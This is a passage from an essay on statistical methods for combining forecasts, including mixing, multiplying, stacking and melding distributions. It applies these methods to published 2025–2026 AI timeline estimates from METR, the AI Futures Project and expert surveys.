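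The model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies, while a model that always fused the signals explained only 56%. In a separate comparison for each participant, the model's average log likelihood was 311 higher than for always fusing, 25 higher than for never fusing, and 18 and 22 higher than for two earlier models. Overfitting is unlikely to explain these results, because parameters fitted to half the data explained 96% of the variance in the other half.

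A second test used another team's experiment, in which people also said whether the sight and sound had one cause. The model explained 72% of the variance in these judgements and 87% of the variance in how far the sight shifted the reported position of the sound. It also accounted for the surprising finding that people placed the sound too far from the sight when they judged the causes to be separate.

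This is a selection effect. Even when the true positions are close, random error sometimes makes the sound seem distant, and people report separate causes on those trials. Sorting estimates into "shared" and "separate" by the size of the gap introduces the same bias, but the two possibilities can be weighted without sorting the estimates.

Later work supports causal inference in general but not exact Bayesian calculation. In *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication*, Mazzi, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) used clips of a speaker whose voice and image were up to 18° apart. Simpler decision rules that closely approximate the Bayesian answer described participants best. People also combined voice and image more readily when the speaker looked up and addressed them, which the researchers attribute to a higher prior probability of a shared source. *Bayesian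 comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* tested how people combine what they see with their sense of balance to judge their direction of movement. When participants did not have to say whether the signals matched, the data could not clearly distinguish causal inference from always combining the signals.

The reason to use the calculation on forecasts is Bayes' rule, not these experiments. People constantly see and hear things together, so they can learn how often a sight and a sound share a source. A forecaster comparing two sources has much less experience and may have to guess the prior probability.

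### Hypotheses that overlap

Mixing requires hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and the lists people naturally write often don't meet this condition. Suppose a project will finish in 2032 unless something delays it, and a parts shortage and a new law would each add six years. If a forecaster lists "shortage" and "law" as rival hypotheses, each implies 2038, and the list leaves out the possibility that both happen and the project finishes in 2044.

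The forecaster can fix this by rewording the hypotheses as "neither", "only the shortage", "only the law" and "both", which are mutually exclusive even though they involve the same causes. If each delay independently has a 40% chance, the four hypotheses have probabilities of 36%, 24%, 24% and 16%. The project then has a 36% chance of finishing in 2032, 48% in 2038 and 16% in 2044.

Near-duplicate models cause a different problem. If someone adds a second version of source A's model and gives all three models equal weight, the mean of the mixture moves from 2038 to 2036 without any new evidence. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) show this problem in a simulation in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. They generated data from a normal distribution centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate models centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, all with the correct standard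 deviation of 1. Adding copies of the model centred on 4 increased that model's weight under Bayesian model averaging and made the predictions worse.

One remedy, a dilution prior, gives less weight to models that are close to one another. A simpler version assigns a weight to each family of models and divides that weight among its members. If A's two versions share half the weight, the mean goes back to 2038.

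### A list that omits the truth

If no model on the list is true, model averaging still gives almost all the probability to the closest one, given enough data. In the same simulation, if 100 observations average exactly 3.4, Bayes' rule with equal priors makes the model centred on 3 about 22,000 times more probable than the model centred on 4.

Statisticians call a problem M-open when the true model is not among the candidates. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) discusses a method in which a language model writes the candidate models, so there is no reason to expect one of them to be true.

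Yao and colleagues recommend predictive stacking. This also produces a mixture, but it chooses the weights that would have predicted the data best. For K models, it maximises

Σᵢ log [w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ)]

where p₁(yᵢ) is the density that model 1 gives to observation i after learning from all the other observations. The weights total one, but they are not probabilities that the models are true. In the simulation, stacking kept a combination of models and predicted better than model averaging except in very small samples. Adding copies of a model made no difference, because they offered no new predictions.

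Stacking can also use a logarithmic pool. Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Locking and Quacking* with two models. One had an adjustable mean and a variance fixed at 1, and the other had an adjustable variance and a mean fixed at 0. In one test, the true mean was 4 and the true variance 3, so both models were wrong. The logarithmic pool was among the best methods in that test and in three others where at least one model was right.

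By a rough calculation, the first model would settle near a mean of 4 with a variance of 1, and the second near a mean of 0 with a variance of 19. A logarithmic pool with 30% of the weight on the first has a mean of about 3.6 and a variance of about 3, which is close to the truth. Multiplicative pooling can therefore help with rival models if each is wrong in a different way. But the justification is that it predicted well, which has to be tested on data.

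A forecaster can't calculate stacking weights from the outcome of a single future event. They could use each source's record on similar questions, but Yao and colleagues found that stacking is unstable with very few observations. They could instead give some weight to a broad distribution to cover possibilities that nobody has listed, much as analysts did with a uniform distribution in the search for Flight 447.

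For example, suppose sources A and B each get 45% of the weight, and a uniform distribution from 2027 to 2127 gets the other 10%. The uniform distribution hardly changes the forecast at first, but if the event has not happened by the start of 2050, its share rises to 88%. Without it, source B would have nearly all the weight, even though B gave only a 2% chance to a date that late.

### Evidence and assumptions in one distribution

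Many distributions reflect both evidence and the consequences of a hypothesis, although the second question presents these as alternatives. Suppose source A started from a prior centred on 2026, source B started from one centred on 2050, and both saw evidence pointing to 2038. If the priors and the evidence all have a standard deviation of 4.2 years, A's posterior is centred on 2032 and B's on 2044, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, as in the opening example.

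In this case the two likelihoods are the same, and the 12-year gap comes entirely from the priors. The calculation for a shared date would be misleading because it treats the two centres as independent readings. It should use the likelihoods instead.

Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, give a method for such cases. Like Dietrich's correction for people with different priors, it divides out each prior, but it forms the group's prior by pooling the individual ones:

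combined(x) ∝ pooled prior(x) × [posterior₁(x) / prior₁(x)] × … × [posteriorₙ(x) / priorₙ(x)]

Goudie and colleagues allow either a linear or a logarithmic pool for the priors. They also consider a full product but find its narrow result the least intuitive.

With an equal linear pool, the combined distribution for A and B depends on whether they used the same evidence. If they did, that evidence should count only once, and the result is the equal mixture of A and B. If they used separate evidence that happened to agree, the result has peaks at 2034 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. Both results differ from the product of A and B, which is narrow and centred on 2038.

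Goudie and colleagues warn that melding can mislead when priors, models or data strongly conflict, and advise investigating the conflict first. The priors in this example are 24 years apart, so the forecasters should discuss why they started from such different dates before pooling. If a source publishes only its final distribution, anyone choosing a rule has to guess how much of that distribution came from evidence.

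## AI timelines estimates of 2025 and 2026

AI timelines published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. They vary because forecasters interpret the same measurements differently, use different models, and define the event they are forecasting in different ways.

### Doubling times from one set of measurements

METR gives AI systems software tasks and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long those people need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. Many forecasts extrapolate from how quickly the horizon doubles.

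METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) gives 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives about four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, had used 5.5 months, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened this to 4 and 4.5 months.

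All four estimates rest on METR's measurements, so they are not independent. The Institute's figure is for METR's 80% horizon, Anthropic's describes METR's trend, and AI Futures changed its estimate because of METR's data.

Multiplying the four estimates, each with a standard deviation of 25 days, gives a distribution centred on 117 days with a standard deviation of 12.5 days. Its 95% range is about 92 to 142 days, which excludes the 89 days that METR itself calculated. A fifth estimate read from the same chart would reduce the standard deviation to about 11 days. But the estimates share their data, so the uncertainty should stay near 25 days however many there are.

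An error in the measurements affects every reading. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long people take to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

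The estimate also depends on the period used to fit the trend. The table extends three of METR's trends from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of 167 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

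These dates follow from competing hypotheses about whether the recent speed of progress will last, so a forecaster should mix them. The recent speed is also hard to judge. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every four months. Two groups could therefore measure time horizons correctly on different kinds of task and disagree by more than a year about when they reach a given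 length.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. It finds that real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Redwood Research had thought that the gap between METR's tasks and company work was not growing rapidly, but Naam finds that it is widening. The company records are evidence separate from METR's chart, but they measure a different quantity, so a forecaster would have to convert them before combining them with METR's figures.

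### The two methods behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, supplied its dates with the help of professional forecasters from FutureSearch. They forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

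The first method extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on an extended version of METR's tasks, which is 16.3 doublings away. Nikola Jurkovic thought it would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, which is ten doublings away.

The authors also considered whether the doubling time would change. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

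d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table applies this to Lifland's medians. It leaves out the further speed-up from AI helping with research, along with adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 37 months | April 2028 |
| The same time | 45% | 73 months | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 168 months | March 2039 |

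Only one of these growth patterns can be right, and each run of the simulation uses only one, so the method mixes them.

The second method, called benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then how long it would take to close seven remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. The gaps include working in large codebases and working without a score that shows whether the last attempt was an improvement. The simulation adds the times because an AI has to close each gap in turn. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's to 75 months, though the median of the total is somewhat different because the distributions are skewed.

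| Superhuman coder, April 2025 medians | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | not estimated |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The forecasters set their overall forecasts by judgement, considering the two methods and outside influences such as geopolitics. Lifland gave significantly more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method. But weights alone cannot explain his median of 2030, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its components, which here are 2027 and 2028. In effect, he added a further hypothesis that something outside both models would cause delay.

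The methods were also far from independent. Both used the same METR doubling time and the same probabilities for the three growth patterns, so their similar dates were weak support for either.

### Uncertainty within and between the models

After Lifland revised both models in May 2025, the time-horizon model had a median of February 2029 and an 80% range from 2026 to 2052. The benchmarks-and-gaps model had a median of March 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. These ranges are wide because the models' inputs, such as the required horizon, are uncertain. The medians are only 13 months apart, so mixing the two distributions would add little to the spread.

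That small gap understates the uncertainty between models, because both could share the same flaw. One structural change, better modelling of diminishing returns to research effort, moved the time-horizon median by 13 months, as much as the difference between the methods. A coding error disclosed in December 2025 had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, which changed the benchmarks-and-gaps median by about nine months.

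FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* endorses the second method but gives a median more than eight years away, which shows how inputs alone can change the estimate.

Critics focused on the forecast's structure. One argued online that two accelerating terms determined the result almost regardless of the other inputs. The first term makes each doubling quicker than the last, and the second lets AI speed up research. The formula above supports part of this argument. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so any required horizon is reached by December 2028.

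The critic also argued that the forecast double counted the recent acceleration in METR's data by using it to support two terms. The acceleration might come from AI already helping researchers, or from long tasks being easier to learn once AI can do shorter ones. An author replied that these are separate mechanisms and that a forecast should include both. That is right, but the acceleration still has to be divided between them, and evidence for one mechanism should give less support to a model that relies on the other.

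One objection to the second method is that people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* accepts the warning but replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires. Another critic pointed out that the forecast for RE-Bench conflicted with the forecast for time horizons. The reply agrees that RE-Bench should perhaps have been dropped, and it withdraws one of the arguments for accelerating growth.

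A more general objection was that nobody's intuitions about such inputs are precise enough to justify a single median. The forecasters replied that every forecast of this kind needs guesses, and that publishing a model at least lets others see and change them. They thought a more rigorous model would have taken much longer and led to similar conclusions. Both sides can cite Lifland's revisions, which moved his medians by 15 and 18 months but left 2027 among the most likely years.

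### Three trends in the 2026 model

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new model at the end of 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation reaching this milestone would take. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

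Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to set that requirement in August. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so with U for uplift and d for the doubling time,

time to automated coder = d × log₂[(U required − 1) / (U now − 1)]

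Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. If the present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of developers, the date becomes May 2029. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported, the date becomes September 2027. Both figures may be biased. METR thought that developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study, and AI Futures suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains.

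The model was run once with each trend, and the results were mixed. The three medians were close, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident than the mixture implied. How much more confidence is justified depends on how correlated the estimates' errors are. If the three estimates have the same standard deviation, independent errors justify a distribution 42% narrower than any one of them. That falls to 18% with a correlation of 0.5 and 7% with a correlation of 0.8.

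The three versions are probably highly correlated, because they share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of computation, and the same people chose all the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland first saw the output of a simplified uplift model. Kokotajlo's small adjustment is therefore reasonable, but fully multiplying the distributions would not be.

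His colleagues widened their forecasts to allow for mistakes in the model. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Mixing the model's forecast, at 85% weight, with a slower forecast of 3% and 23% would produce the same figures. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving his forecast for a superhuman coder from his model's December 2028 to 2030. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

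As a further check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare actual progress with the scenario's in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first estimated progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%, which implies an automated coder in mid-2027. The comparison also includes uplift among its measures, so its agreement with the uplift model is only partly new evidence.

### A surprising result in November

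On 5 November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, their most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%.

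They responded partly by keeping the simulated histories that matched the new estimate and discarding the others. This multiplies the distribution by a likelihood, as the analysts of Flight 447 did when they reweighted their simulated wreck positions. The filtered model gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the automated coder. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth.

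However, filtering on 1.7 treats the estimate as certain. Suppose the model gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 and 96% to a much smaller one. If METR's finding was 100 times as probable under the large speed-up as under the smaller one, the chance of the large speed-up should rise to 81%. If it was only ten times as probable, the chance should rise to 29%. METR's wide range is a reason to use a modest likelihood ratio. *Mother Jones*' "The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?" (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders could not judge how reliable the estimate is.

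Several simple extrapolations were also tried, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They used Anthropic's record of automated research tasks, its employees' reports of their own productivity and measures of its models. Because so much of the evidence comes from one company, the agreement between the dates should add little confidence.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a 2027 arrival a little below 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that people should already have expected METR's finding from the companies' earlier statements. If so, the report overlaps with old evidence, and someone who had already believed the companies should change their forecast less.

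### Different events and conditions

The disagreements between these forecasts and surveys are larger. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters.

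| Source | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 from Kokotajlo's simple uplift model |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
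| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |

The two Metaculus dates from the same day are four years apart because they are for different events, which forecasters expect to happen one after the other. Multiplying or mixing their distributions would therefore be a mistake. An automated coder and the Institute's AGI are also different events, since AI could replace programmers long before it surpasses nearly all lawyers and accountants.

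Conditional estimates also need converting to unconditional ones. The Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose someone thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and that AI has a 50% chance of outperforming top experts before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

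A gap of two decades remains after matching the definitions. The AI Futures milestone for all cognitive work compares AI with top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the Institute's definition of AGI. However, the Institute requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures milestone allows a few exceptions. These definitions are close enough that the remaining gap must mostly reflect different beliefs about progress. Some of it may be due to timing, because the Institute's panel answered six months before METR's report.

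This example treats the last two as one event and ignores the conditions. It assumes that source A's median is one year after the end of 2026 and source B's is 24 years after. It also assumes that each distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of three.

| Arrival | Source A | Source B | Product | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 74% | 1% | 12% | 37% |
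| 2029–2036 | 25% | 20% | 70% | 22% |
| 2037 or later | 2% | 79% | 18% | 40% |

The product and the mixture both have medians near the end of 2031. But the product gives a 70% probability to the middle period, which is unlikely according to both sources. Multiplying is a poor choice here because the forecasters have read much of the same evidence and disagree mainly about what follows from it, especially whether AI can sharply accelerate its own development. Something like A is right if it can, and something like B otherwise. An equal mixture is a simple starting point for someone who cannot judge between them.

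### Broad timelines and plans for short ones

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should hold broad timelines. He reasoned that because well-informed people disagree, a narrow forecast assigns very little probability to one's peers seeing things more clearly. He suggested a mixture of three experts' distributions from 2023 as a sensible guide. Since 2023, the earliest of the three had moved later and the latest had moved earlier.

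Individual forecasters were uncertain too. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He worried that headlines giving a single year would mislead planners and discredit forecasters once that year had passed. Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened since METR's November report, which weakens Ord's example, but experts still disagree as widely as before.

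A commenter replied that most people working on AI risk should still focus on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, the world will be more like today's and so easier to plan for, and the danger will probably be greater. Work on short timelines also tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, while slow projects may finish too late if it arrives soon. The commenter estimated a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

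Ord agreed that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thought that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly toward one. Someone else doubted this, because so few of them were trying to gain more time. Zvi considered a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

Much of this dispute concerns what to do with a distribution, not how to form one. The expected value of a project is

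Σ P(period) × value of the project if AI arrives in that period

Ord's case for breadth is about the probabilities and the reply is mostly about the values, so a person can accept the mixture and still prioritize short timelines.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects. Emergency plans would be ready immediately but out of date by 2029. A training programme for officials would help only if AI arrives from 2029 to 2036. A new research field would take ten years to mature. Each project is worth 100 points if AI arrives during the period when it would help, and nothing otherwise.

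| Project | Expected value under the product | Expected value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 12 | 37 |
| Training programme | 70 | 22 |
| New research field | 18 | 40 |

The foundation would fund the training programme if it used the product, but that is the worst choice under the mixture. The mixture narrowly favours the research field, and emergency plans would overtake it if work for an early arrival had 10% more leverage. Under the product, such work would need more than five times the leverage to overtake the training programme. If the foundation could split its money, the mixture could justify funding both the emergency plans and the research field.

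The choice between multiplying and mixing matters less for some decisions. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving first, so the book would keep 80% of its value. In the example above, the product and the mixture each give about a 50% chance of arrival within five years, so an author would discount the book's value by about half under either rule.

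### Evidence that can be multiplied

Useful separate evidence about AI timelines comes from measurements with different sources of error, such as METR's investigation at Anthropic and the OpenAI records that Naam describes. These come from different companies and use different methods, so their errors are at least partly independent. Both are evidence about how much AI is accelerating AI research, although the acceleration may differ between companies, and the OpenAI records measure task lengths rather than the overall pace of research.

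A forecaster can reweight rival models by how probable each one made a new finding. Suppose the AI Futures model as it stood in August starts with a weight of 60%, a model with stronger feedback from AI to AI research starts with 15%, and one with little feedback starts with 25%. Suppose also that, if METR's estimate is reliable, a finding like the one in November had a 4% chance under the first model, 30% under the second and 1% under the third. The 4% is roughly what Kokotajlo's model gave, and the other figures are invented.

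Because Anthropic withheld so much, we allow a 30% chance that the estimate is unreliable. If it is, such a finding had a 10% chance under every hypothesis. The chance of the finding under the August model is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%, and we calculate its chance under the other hypotheses in the same way. We also assume that slow growth in OpenAI's records had chances of 20%, 10% and 40% under the three hypotheses.

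| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of METR's finding | Weight after it | Chance of OpenAI's records | Weight after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August model | 60% | 5.8% | 43% | 20% | 49% |
| Stronger feedback | 15% | 24% | 45% | 10% | 25% |
| Little feedback | 25% | 3.7% | 12% | 40% | 26% |

METR's finding triples the weight on stronger feedback, and the OpenAI records then reverse much of that change. If the forecaster had simply trusted METR's estimate, stronger feedback would have reached 63% after the first step and little feedback would have fallen to 3%. As in the formula from the search for Flight 447, the forecaster should also update the probabilities of the dates within each hypothesis before mixing the three distributions.

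The probability that no AI will outperform top experts by the start of 2029 is 26% under source A and 99% under source B. If none does by then, updating an equal mixture of the two would lower A's weight from 50% to 21%.
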